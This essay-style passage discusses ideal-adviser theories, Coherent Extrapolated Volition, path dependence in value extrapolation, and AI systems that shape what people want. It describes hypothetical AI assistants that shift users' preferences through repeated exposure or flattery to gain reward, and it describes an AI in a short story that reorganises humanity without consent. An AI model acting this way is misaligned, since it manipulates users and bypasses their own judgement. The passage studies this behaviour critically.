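### What defenders say

Campbell replies by making the comparison more manageable. His adviser can enter and leave lives whenever and as often as she likes, and each time she enters one, she forgets that she has ever been anyone else. He compares this to having a dream that seems real while it lasts, then remembering it clearly on waking. She can recall how each moment felt at the time, whatever she thought of it later.

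She then compares the lives in pairs. The better life gets two points and the worse one gets none. If neither seems better after repeated visits, each gets one point. Suppose life X beats life Y, and life Z ties with both. X scores three points, Z two and Y one, so she ranks Z between X and Y even though it seemed about as good as each of them.

This answers much of Sobel's worry about memory, but only for a narrower question. Campbell wants to measure how good a life feels from the inside, so his adviser ranks lives by how satisfying they are rather than by which one she prefers, partly because her own traits and commitments could corrupt her preferences. The woman who rejects F may never have denied that life there would feel good, yet an AI that used this ranking would overrule her on that ground. It might also put wireheading near the top.

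In a 2006 doctoral thesis that Gwern discusses, Anton Tupa questions whether the adviser needs to live these lives. He thinks she could evaluate them well from factual knowledge alone, because knowing what something is like doesn't tell her how good it is. If he is right, she could learn about F without getting used to it. But she would lose the vividness that Railton and Brandt wanted, and she might reject F the way the man in the sushi example rejected raw fish.

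Norlin suggests giving the adviser less information. If she knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing, she can stay recognisably the same person, and Rosati's arguments don't apply. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell us when the adviser should stop imagining a future. The woman is capable of knowing F both as she did at time 1 and as she did after a month of imagining it, and her judgement depends on which we choose.

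Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a different part of Rosati's argument. Rosati had argued that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, even though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. So if the woman wants to remain someone who cares about public science, her adviser should take that into account before recommending a life in which she would stop caring.

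Gwern replies that Sobel demands too much, because his argument assumes that the adviser must never make a mistake. We judge lives imperfectly all the time, and an imperfect adviser could still be useful. This reply is convincing for random errors, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But exposure may consistently bias an adviser's judgement towards whatever she has spent the most time with, and making more comparisons in the same way would not remove that bias.

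### How the debate reached AI

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) brought full-information accounts into an argument about how to give a very powerful AI its goals. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined an unstoppable genie that literally enforces whatever moral theory people give it. Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that have the same pleasant experience forever. They expected existing moral theories to have such unwanted results, and recommended value extrapolation as a promising alternative. They placed CEV in the same family as Brandt's and Railton's theories.

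Muehlhauser and Helm thought extrapolation could leave room for moral progress, simplify people's values and bring them closer together. For example, two people who worship different gods might agree more if both learned that neither god exists. Desensitisation makes these benefits look less secure. A person's values might also become simpler because long reflection had weakened or removed some of them, and people might agree because they had all got used to the same thing. Muehlhauser and Helm also asked how well our values would withstand an imperfect extrapolation, and singled out the "grown up farther together" part of CEV as especially vulnerable.

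A year later, Muehlhauser and Williamson responded to Sobel's objections. They point out that Railton was trying to define a person's good, so a single wrong answer counts against his account. CEV, by contrast, is only meant to help an AI find out what is good for people, and the AI could make some mistakes and still produce a future worth living in.

That helps, but it raises a question about what the AI is trying to find out. The philosopher David Enoch made a related point in 2005, which a reader of *Against utilitarianism* quotes. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if extrapolation is a way of measuring a person's good, it has to measure something that the measuring doesn't change. Muehlhauser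 and Williamson leave open what extrapolation would be measuring.

Sobel also objected that a person's perspective changes over time, so the same person has many informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. This is the problem of time 1 and time 2. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would vote and trade with one another over what she should have.

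The parliament avoids the problems of the serial and amnesia models because no member has to live every life or lose her memory. But as Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge, no member can compare her life with all the others, and if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, a random selection could produce a parliament of mostly mad members. The simulated people might also be conscious, in which case the AI would have moral obligations to them.

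Some members would have got used to F and others would not. Someone would have to decide how many seats each group gets, and that decision could settle the vote.

### What a superintelligence could avoid

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* that an AI wouldn't have to live the lives it compares. It could work from an abstract model of what would happen to the person in each life, without having to forget anything. Several of the objections would then disappear. A superintelligence wouldn't need lifetimes to learn enough, its memories wouldn't fade, and there is no particular reason to think the comparison would drive it mad.

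Yudkowsky also offers an answer to Sobel's strangest objection, that an adviser used to a perfect existence might decide the actual person would be better off dead. The adviser might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. Yudkowsky suspects that this comes from the human habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to our current situation, with losses typically weighing about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. An AI that judged outcomes directly wouldn't see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. If he is right, an AI could avoid at least this effect of getting used to a perfect existence.

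He found it much harder to say how an AI should compare lives when having lived one affects the judgement of another. He doubts that living a life always makes someone the best judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather it judged possible experiences by his current values, including his current views on whether to satisfy desires he might acquire later. He admits that this moves Sobel's problem without solving it.

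This is clearly the right approach for heroin. For F, it mostly means siding with the woman's judgement at time 1, which isn't neutral either. Her current values also may not settle whether public science matters more to her than the joy of discovery. Lonnie's case is different because he already wanted to feel better, so an AI could work out that he should drink clear fluids without predicting any change in his values.

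To fill that gap, the AI would probably have to predict what she would think after considering F, which brings back the remaining objections. Although the AI can examine F without being changed, the woman in its prediction can't. The AI has to choose how she learns about F, so Velleman's objection applies. Its choice could tempt or disgust her in ways that have little to do with whether F is good, as Gibbard feared. A more intelligent AI could predict her response to each presentation more accurately, but that accuracy alone wouldn't determine which response to trust.

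Rosati's objection about authority may even become stronger. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the extrapolated person knows everything the AI knows and can think as fast as it does. Gaining those abilities would change the woman far more than a month of imagining F. If the AI reported that her extrapolated self approved of F, she could reasonably ask what had persuaded that self, and the AI might have no answer she could understand.

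## Does the order of exposure decide what extrapolation finds?

The order in which the extrapolated self encountered facts, arguments and imagined futures may have helped persuade her. Suppose an AI predicts the woman's reflection twice, using the same facts, arguments and imagined futures but in a different order each time. If she ends up wanting F in one prediction and rejecting it in the other, her extrapolated preference shows *path dependence*, meaning that the result depends on the order of the steps that led to it. The AI would have two answers and no obvious reason to prefer either.

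### How CEV handles uncertainty and change

In his 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky defined three quantities an AI would use to judge how far to trust an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

*Spread* measures how unpredictable a wish is. A man might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, either because the outcome is truly random or because nobody can work it out. Path dependence would create spread, because if the woman wants F after half of the possible orders of reflection and rejects it after the other half, the AI can't predict what she would want.

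*Muddle* measures self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she couldn't make enough sense of the wish even to be annoyed by it.

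These quantities affect how much the AI does. Before it acts, many people's extrapolated wishes have to agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Yudkowsky thinks blocking an action should be easier than getting one approved. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Distance and spread should also weaken a wish for the AI to do something much faster than a wish for it not to. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but Yudkowsky doesn't think it is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If the predictions become too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

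These rules offer some protection against desensitisation. If the woman comes to accept F only because it has stopped seeming strange, the AI will find her acceptance hard to justify to her present self. Her later "yes" is therefore at some distance and counts for less than her present "no", which is at no distance. An AI that followed the rules would be slow to build F just because she would accept it after a month of imagining it.

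But spread only measures disagreement between predictions. If every prediction includes enough exposure to make her accept F, the predictions will agree and the AI will find little spread. Muddle may not reveal the problem either, because someone who gets used to whatever she is given is content with any outcome, unlike the man with the banana, who is unhappy with all of them.

The rules also depend on somebody objecting. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to reach far enough to reveal which of today's ordinary practices will horrify us later, as slavery does now. Future selves who had got used to a harmful practice would not be horrified by it, so they would not object.

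An AI running CEV also might not follow these rules. Yudkowsky changed his mind about them before he finished the paper. He came to think they belonged mainly in a society that humanity might later choose to live in, because in the AI's starting procedure they could make it too hard to agree on large improvements. He thought the starting procedure might still include them if they didn't get in the way.

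The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives people more direct control. The AI should count only the desires and parts of a person's character that she would want counted. It checks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before extrapolating his volition. The woman could use this to exclude the effects of sheer repetition, just as Fred can exclude his hatred of Steve.

The difficulty is deciding which version of her to ask. Yudkowsky points out that you can't define a made-up quality, "flongy", by asking what definition you would choose if you were flongier. He suggests starting with the present person. The AI predicts what she would think if she knew more and thought faster, asks that self what wisdom is, and then asks the wiser self the same question, keeping track of how far each self is from the present one. But each self chooses how the AI will predict the next.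 If the early steps include a lot of time imagining F, she may decide that the effects of exposure should count after all.

Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as they were all good places to live. He thought a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change humanity's destiny, and that his own interest in extrapolation could be traced to a Greg Egan novel.

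### A model with two futures

An illustrative model shows when order matters. Its numbers are invented and come from no experiment. A person imagines one of two futures, A or B, and rates it. After she has imagined it n times, her rating is:

rating = b − 10 × 0.8^n

Here b is the rating she would settle on once she was completely used to that future. The rest is shock, which starts at 10 points and loses a fifth of what remains with each exposure. b is 4 for A and 5 for B. She finds a future acceptable if she rates it above zero.

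| Times imagined | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | −5.0 |
| 1 | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| 3 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| 5 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| 7 | +1.9 | +2.9 |
| 10 | +2.9 | +3.9 |
| No limit | approaches +4 | approaches +5 |

She prefers B to A whenever she has imagined them equally often, but at first she rejects both. Suppose an AI repeatedly shows her one future until she accepts it, then stops. If it starts with A, she accepts A after five exposures and never sees B. If it starts with B, she accepts B after four, so the result depends on which future the AI shows her first.

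If the AI shows her each future five times and then asks which she prefers, she picks B, regardless of which she saw first. But if it showed her A seven times and B five times, she would slightly prefer A.

With unlimited exposure, she accepts every future with a b above zero. She would accept a dreary future with a b of 0.5 after 14 exposures, but would still rate it well below B. Her ranking is therefore still usable after long exposure, even though her acceptance is no longer a useful test. An AI that asked only "could she come to accept this?" would get a yes for almost anything she didn't permanently dislike.

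Equal exposure is less fair if some shocks fade faster than others. Suppose the shock of A loses 30% of its remaining size each time instead of 20%. After five exposures each, she rates A at 2.3 and B at 1.7, so she picks A. B doesn't overtake A until the ninth exposure. There is evidence that disgust may fade more slowly than fear, so a disgusting future might need far more time than a frightening one before anyone could compare them fairly.

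So far, getting used to one future hasn't affected how she sees the other. If it does, order can matter permanently. Suppose that once she accepts a future, she judges others by its standards and rates each of them 2 points lower. (The serial model of the ideal adviser has a similar problem.) If she imagines A five times and then B five times, she rates A at +0.7 and B at −0.3. In the opposite order, she rates B at +1.7 and A at −1.3. More exposure doesn't remove the effect, because if A came first, her ratings approach 4 for A and 3 for B.

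An AI could discover this by predicting both orders and finding that they lead to different choices. CEV calls this spread, and the AI would leave both options open. It would get no such warning about the dreary future, because she would come to accept it in either order.

The model leaves out a lot, including that real shock may grow before it fades and that liking may fall again after too many exposures. It also doesn't define b. If b measures how good a future really is for her, long and equal exposure to each future finds the best one, but if b only measures how well she can adapt to a future, the same procedure finds the one that is easiest to get used to.

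### Marcello's objection

In 2008 the LessWrong commenter Marcello raised a more general doubt about extrapolation. A person's mood when she hears a moral argument may affect whether she comes to trust it, and the arguments she already trusts affect how she judges the next one. A tiny difference early on could grow until it changed the conclusion.

Suppose that on the evening after a tedious lecture, the woman hears an argument that textbooks take the joy out of discovery, and it convinces her. A week later, someone argues that public knowledge helps people catch frauds, but she thinks the joy matters much more. If she had heard the same two arguments in the opposite order, starting with the one about frauds on the day she read about a fake cancer cure, the argument about joy might have struck her as frivolous.

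Yudkowsky replied that an AI should act where the predictions agree and do nothing where they don't. Another commenter, orthonormal, later defended CEV by imagining an AI that predicts what a thousand copies of a thoughtful person would decide if they lived together comfortably and had all the time they wanted. The AI would act only on a plan that a large majority of the copies supported. Small changes to this arrangement might produce very different plans, but orthonormal would be fairly happy with one picked at random. There can be several good outcomes even if others, such as a world full of paperclips, are bad.

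These replies work only if the predictions agree about something important, and some critics doubt that they would. The kidney studies are mildly reassuring, because people wavered mainly when the options were close. Mood might therefore affect a choice between F and a similar alternative, but it is unlikely to affect one between F and a solar system full of paperclips.

Chance moods are also easier for an AI to deal with than exposure. They push people in different directions, so the AI could make many predictions with different moods and look for what the predictions have in common. In the simple version of the model above, exposure always pushes towards acceptance, so making more predictions would only make the AI more confident of the same mistake.

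The method of extrapolation is another source of variation. Brian Tomasik, in *CEV*, describes people's values as a thousand random fragments left over from evolution and from what each person happened to meet. He thinks an AI could extrapolate them in an astronomical number of ways, and that the outcome might change drastically if its method made some fragments more salient than others. He also doubts that longer thought would bring everyone together, since people who have thought long and hard about abortion still disagree. (He later became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV, as a form of compromise.)

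One of his readers replied that CEV leaves some things open but could produce only a small part of all possible value systems, and that he thought these better as a group than any alternative he knew of. Another asked what was left if CEV didn't specify whom to include, how to extrapolate their wishes or how to reconcile them. Yudkowsky's paper specifies a good deal more than this question implies, since it says in which directions to extrapolate, but it doesn't specify an order of exposure.

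### Small steps to a bad end

In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines an AI extrapolating his own wishes. He starts out wanting to be more altruistic, so the second Armstrong cares more about other people, and then about animals too. The third can't see why humans should count for more than other sentient creatures, so he values them all equally. The fourth finds the boundary of sentience arbitrary and extends his concern to all living things. But viruses blur the boundary of life, so the fifth values everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Since there may be beauty in anything, the sixth values everything. The seventh is distressed that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve whatever is left in a world where nothing changes.

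Each version of Armstrong approves of the next, but the first would be appalled by the last. Armstrong claims only that his values might drift like this. He thinks a person may be right to trust the person he wants to be without trusting that person's judgement about whom to become next. When his extrapolated values conflict sharply with his starting ones, he wants the starting ones to take precedence.

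The process resembles the way a therapist treats a phobia, with each step close enough to the last that it causes little alarm, but the steps are arguments, so it isn't simply desensitisation. The first Armstrong would probably recoil if someone described the seventh's plan to him, but the sixth already values rocks, so the plan is a small change for him. In the model, too, a person who has reached the fifth exposure no longer reacts as she did at the first.

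One reply is that the seventh Armstrong's values have authority because the first Armstrong chose the path that led to them. Armstrong answers that if this is where the path leads, he will choose a different one. He isn't sure whether to become less altruistic, stop altering his own motives or avoid learning more. Each would mean giving up something that sounds good to him, but he would do at least one of them before accepting the result.

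A reader compared Armstrong to children who foresee that they will grow up to care more about work and less about play. The children might call this the problem of growing up and look for a safe way to prevent it. The comparison is good because it shows that a person's horror at a later self may be a symptom of immaturity. But another reader doubted that adults have changed so much, arguing that they deal with jobs and bills mostly so that they can keep living a life they would have enjoyed as children. The seventh Armstrong can't say anything similar to the first, because the first wanted to help people and would be dead.

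CEV's distance rule answers this particular story by adding up the steps instead of judging each one separately, so the AI would give little weight to a plan that the first Armstrong couldn't understand or accept. His objection to dying would also count as a strong "no". This works well for a disaster anyone can recognise. For F, it again favours the woman's first judgement, and it would likewise favour a child's judgement over that of a future self who wanted to work.

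### Is any idealisation privileged?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) looks for a reason to think that one order of reflection, or one way of improving a person, is correct and all the others are distortions, and he doesn't find one. He is criticizing a view he calls *idealizing subjectivism*, which he had long treated as his best guess about ethics. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after an ideal process of improvement.

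The words "and because" mean that the process *makes* things valuable instead of detecting their value, so nobody can test it by checking its results. Carlsmith contrasts people with a simple robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular place in its code. Anyone could make the robot cleverer and check that its goal had stayed the same. People have no separate goal to check, because their values are jumbled together with their beliefs and habits of thought, and idealisation is supposed to turn this jumble into something definite.

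Carlsmith imagines his idealised self as "Galaxy Joe", a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors, and says it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has understood something precious or has turned into an alien.

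In a more ordinary example, a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his ideal self has read it, his idealised values are selfish and he would call the novel a revelation. If his ideal self hasn't read it, he remains an altruist and considers it brainwashing. The test of whether a process would make someone accept anything doesn't rule out the novel, because the novel changes readers through what it says. The test also counts against harmless attachments, since, as Carlsmith notes, people would have grown attached to a different home town or family if they had grown up with one.

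One way to choose a process is to ignore the person's own attitudes and give her full information. Carlsmith finds this the most appealing option, because someone with full information isn't missing anything she could learn from the world. But the order in which she reads books or has experiences may lead her to very different values, even if she eventually reads and experiences all the same things. He notes that this happens in ordinary life, as when someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, and starts reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. Full information also doesn't determine how people should settle conflicts between the things they want for their own sake.

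Another way is to use whatever process the person favours, as CEV does when it appeals to the people we wish we were. Carlsmith replies that people may be just as confused about how to reflect as they are about what they want. Someone's choice of process might depend on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he had read some books. If we asked him which of these situations best represented his real view, his answer might depend on the same things. Relying on the process he favours also oddly protects his opinions about reflection from revision. If he learned that his favourite method would make him give up something he cherishes, he might reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the method.

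The remaining option is to use the process that the person would favour *after* idealisation. This is circular unless we already know how to idealise him. We could look for a process that he would endorse after going through it, but Carlsmith thinks far too many would qualify. Brainwashing could, just as Arneson's pill would.

This makes it less likely that CEV's clause about our wishes could settle the case of F. Whether we count the effects of exposure or ignore them, the wishes we extrapolate could favor the policy we used.

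Carlsmith thinks people can still use reflection to correct plain mistakes about how to get what they want, and can choose to treat some hypothetical selves as better advisers than others. But he thinks they can't leave the whole decision to a self they would become. In his essay's summary, he says that people have to create themselves actively, often in the here and now. This is sensible advice for a person, but it is less useful to an AI that has to act before she has finished creating herself.

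### Would different paths converge?

None of this would matter much in practice if nearly every reasonable path led to the same values. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that, apart from obvious missteps, the order in which people read, learn and reflect makes little difference. Even without full convergence, he thinks few of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to making helium or eating bricks. He might be right to defer to any of those selves despite their differences. A lack of precision doesn't rule out the approach either, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes.

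Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement. People often disagree because they have the facts wrong or have reasoned badly, and extrapolation would correct both. Some disagreements also come from impulses that people would rather not have. He adds that kind wishes tend to support one another, while hatreds cancel out. For example, Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

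In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more doubtful. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and be motivated to act on it. They grant that advanced AI could help a great deal. Each person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, and compare the results from different starting points. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think people could reason without any factual or logical mistakes and still reach very different moral views.

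People's present agreement about values may not survive further reflection, because they have done so little of it so far. Two people who start in the same place and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. Today, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both want to cure diseases. With enough technology, the first might fill the world with undifferentiated bliss, in which hardly anyone would have a preference left to satisfy.

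Forethought also doubts that past moral progress shows that people are heading towards the truth. We judge progress by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved in the right direction. The spread of liberal values may have depended on who industrialised first and who won the Second World War. Familiarity could also help explain why history looks like progress, because if people tend to approve of the world they grew up in, every generation will see the changes that led to its own world as improvements, whatever those changes were.

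Much depends on whether there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. If there are, Moorhouse and MacAskill think people are more likely to converge on true beliefs, but expect the truth to seem weird and even alien to most people, who may refuse to act on it or prefer not to learn it. Exposure might then help, because people who had got used to a strange truth would find it easier to live by.

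If there are no such facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect convergence at all. Two people might both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. They would also reflect in different ways. One might trust her intuitions and the other simple theories, and each would have to decide how far to move from their starting views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these open choices *free parameters*, and the order of exposure could easily help to set them.

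How much this matters depends on how close to the best future we need to get. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. It measures value by comparing gambles, so a future falls short of mostly great if a 50/50 gamble between the best feasible future and near-term extinction would be better. A future that falls short could still be wonderful by present standards, and many people would refuse that gamble.

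They suggest that the value of a future may depend on many factors multiplied together, such as how people treat digital minds and how they weigh happiness against suffering. For example, a future that scored 80% on each of five factors would have only about a third of the possible value. If so, different orders of reflection could produce futures that everyone enjoys, but most of those futures would lack most of the possible value. Someone who rejects this way of measuring value, as orthonormal's reply suggests he might, can be satisfied with any of the good futures.

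Convergence would not prove that reflection had worked, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about ideas that people are likely to adopt merely by considering them, and that are then very hard to escape. Carlsmith imagines one that every version of him adopts on the way to full information, whatever precautions he takes. Getting used to things could cause a milder false convergence, if almost everyone who spends long enough on F ends up accepting it, whatever path they take.

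Moorhouse and MacAskill are still not very pessimistic. A narrow target can be easy to hit when people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to fly. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

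Much of that hope comes from trade. Even if only a minority reach the right view, they may be able to bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary future, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible, however strange the minds that feel it. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group the other galaxies within reach, which would give both nearly everything they want.

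People can make a bargain like this without all agreeing, but they need to know what they want when they make it. Many people who reject F today might give something up to keep it out of their own galaxy. If they had got used to F first, they might instead give something up to live in it. The date of the bargain, and what people had spent time imagining beforehand, could therefore affect how much of the universe ended up like F.

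## What if an AI chooses what people get used to?

If people come to want the futures they have spent time imagining, then whoever chooses what they imagine can influence what they want. An AI that talks to people every day, or picks what they read and watch, is in a good position to do this. Suppose its training rewards it for satisfying people's preferences. It can succeed by meeting the preferences they already have, but it can also use repeated exposure to shift those preferences toward what it provides, without lying to them.

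### An AI that never lies and never touches a mind

In Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009), a married man called Stephen Grass wakes up on Mars in a rejuvenated body, next to a beautiful woman who was created five minutes earlier. A withered figure explains that someone built an AI to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions, including that it should never want to lie or tamper with anyone's mind. The AI decided that men and women can't make each other as happy as purpose-made partners could. So it sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, gave everyone a new partner, and expects humanity to be "considerably happier starting around a week from now".

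When Stephen protests, the AI tells him that it can already predict every argument he will make. It also knows how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen this, but nobody programmed it to care. One precaution does work, and the AI dies during the conversation, once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. The changes it has made to people's lives remain.

The AI keeps its promise not to tamper with minds. It changes people's circumstances and leaves them to adjust, but it doesn't rely on adjustment alone, because it also designed the new partners to please them. An AI running CEV would presumably give great weight to the objections of nearly everyone alive now. But if it went by what it predicted those people would want after a few happy years on Mars, it might find much less opposition.

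One reader of the story suggested wishing for a future in which he wouldn't regret the wish. Another replied that a genie could grant this by making him unable to feel regret. Getting him used to the result would satisfy the wish just as well, and more gently.

### Preferences that the system can change

An assistant could do something similar on a much smaller scale. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she might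 have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instruction.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of decisions made over time. A standard Markov decision process consists of the situations that can occur, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward.

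Carroll and colleagues' version, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, adds the person's *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. The same step can get different scores depending on which state's reward function is used. If no policy is best under the reward functions of all the states she could reach, they call the case *normatively ambiguous*.

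In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who at first never wants to see them. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them, and if it stops, he goes back to how he was. Most people would trust the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which Bob to trust.

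An example with invented numbers shows how much trouble this causes. On each of 30 evenings, an assistant chooses whether to give a woman an evening of X or leave her alone. She starts out rating an evening of X at −10. The day after an evening of X, she rates another one at +10, but an evening without it returns her rating to −10. She always rates an evening alone at 0.

X could be propaganda that makes cruelty to a minority look normal, or choir practice, which she is sure she will hate but soon comes to love. The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

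| Objective | Whose ratings count | Score for 30 evenings of X | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers on each evening, as it happens | −10 + (29 × 10) = 280 | Gives her X |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, looking back | 300 | Gives her X |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | −300 | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | −300 | Leaves her alone |
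| Constrained real-time reward | Hers on each evening, but the assistant may not change how her state develops | Ruled out | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next evening only | −10 for the first evening | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever state the designers consider correct | 300 or −300 | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state she could reach, none of which may prefer that the assistant had done nothing | Ruled out | Leaves her alone |

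An assistant that maximises real-time or final reward gives her both the choir and the propaganda. One that uses initial reward, natural shifts, constrained real-time reward, myopic reward or ParetoUD protects her from the propaganda but also keeps her out of the choir. Only privileged reward can get both cases right, and it requires the designers to already know which version of her to trust in each case.

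Carroll and colleagues place CEV under privileged reward. That seems fair, since CEV judges outcomes by the wishes of one chosen version of people. CEV at least offers a method for choosing that version, though the method may itself involve exposure.

Under Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, the assistant considers only policies that every reachable version of the person likes at least as much as inaction. Among these, it chooses one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This allows it to change people when all their possible selves would welcome the change, such as by teaching someone to read if neither her illiterate self nor her literate self would object. But if any reachable self strongly objects, the assistant may have to do nothing.

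The cautious objectives are also less safe than they look in the table. Suppose the propaganda had reached the woman before she got the assistant. Under initial reward, the assistant would give her more of it every evening, and if she recovered, it would try to draw her back to it. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

Serving someone's initial preferences can even turn him against them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would motivate him to become a poet and to remain one, though he would then hate it and rate every day at −10. The same could happen under CEV if people's extrapolated selves chose a future that made the actual people miserable, though CEV might count that misery as a reason to choose differently.

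### Planning for a week or a month

How far ahead a system plans can determine whether it tries to change someone. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that a system that maximises real-time reward will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person would, in the long run, give higher ratings than she ever could without changing. Any reward lost during the transition is lost only once, while the higher ratings add reward for the rest of the period the system plans over.

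Getting used to a shocking future is this kind of investment. In the two-future model from the discussion of path dependence, the woman's rating of future A starts at −6 and climbs towards +4. If a system adds up her ratings from the start of each evening, the total stays negative for 11 evenings and becomes positive on the twelfth. A system that planned a week ahead would leave her alone, but one that planned a month ahead would show her A every evening. A system that planned more than 100 evenings ahead would even show her the dreary future, which she never rates above 0.5, if it had nothing better to offer.

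A recommendation system that plans only one step ahead will keep choosing clickbait, because clickbait gets an immediate click even though it teaches people to distrust the system's recommendations. A system that plans further ahead can account for that loss of trust, and Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans that far ahead may also find ways to change what people want.

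Some existing training methods resemble the two objectives that encourage influence. A recommender system that learns from clicks is rewarded based on the user's state at the moment of clicking, which is close to real-time reward. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to final reward. By the time raters judge an answer, it may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues present these matches as approximate and think the same analysis helps explain why chatbots learn to tell people what they want to hear.

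Two simplifications limit what we can learn from the model about extrapolation. It includes only cognitive states that a person could actually reach, which probably leaves out the vastly better-informed selves whose preferences CEV would use. It also cannot directly represent a preference about being changed, such as Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests. An assistant that could take that preference into account might handle her case better than any objective in the table.

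### Can AI systems already change attitudes?

AI systems can change people's minds by argument. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, with effects that lasted at least two months. They also cite debates, reported in 2025, in which the language model GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was trying to persuade. (That figure leaves out debates in which the two were equally persuasive.)

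Arguments can persuade people without being honest. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. Checking those claims would offer some protection, but much less against a system that tells people only true things and chooses which ones they see every day.

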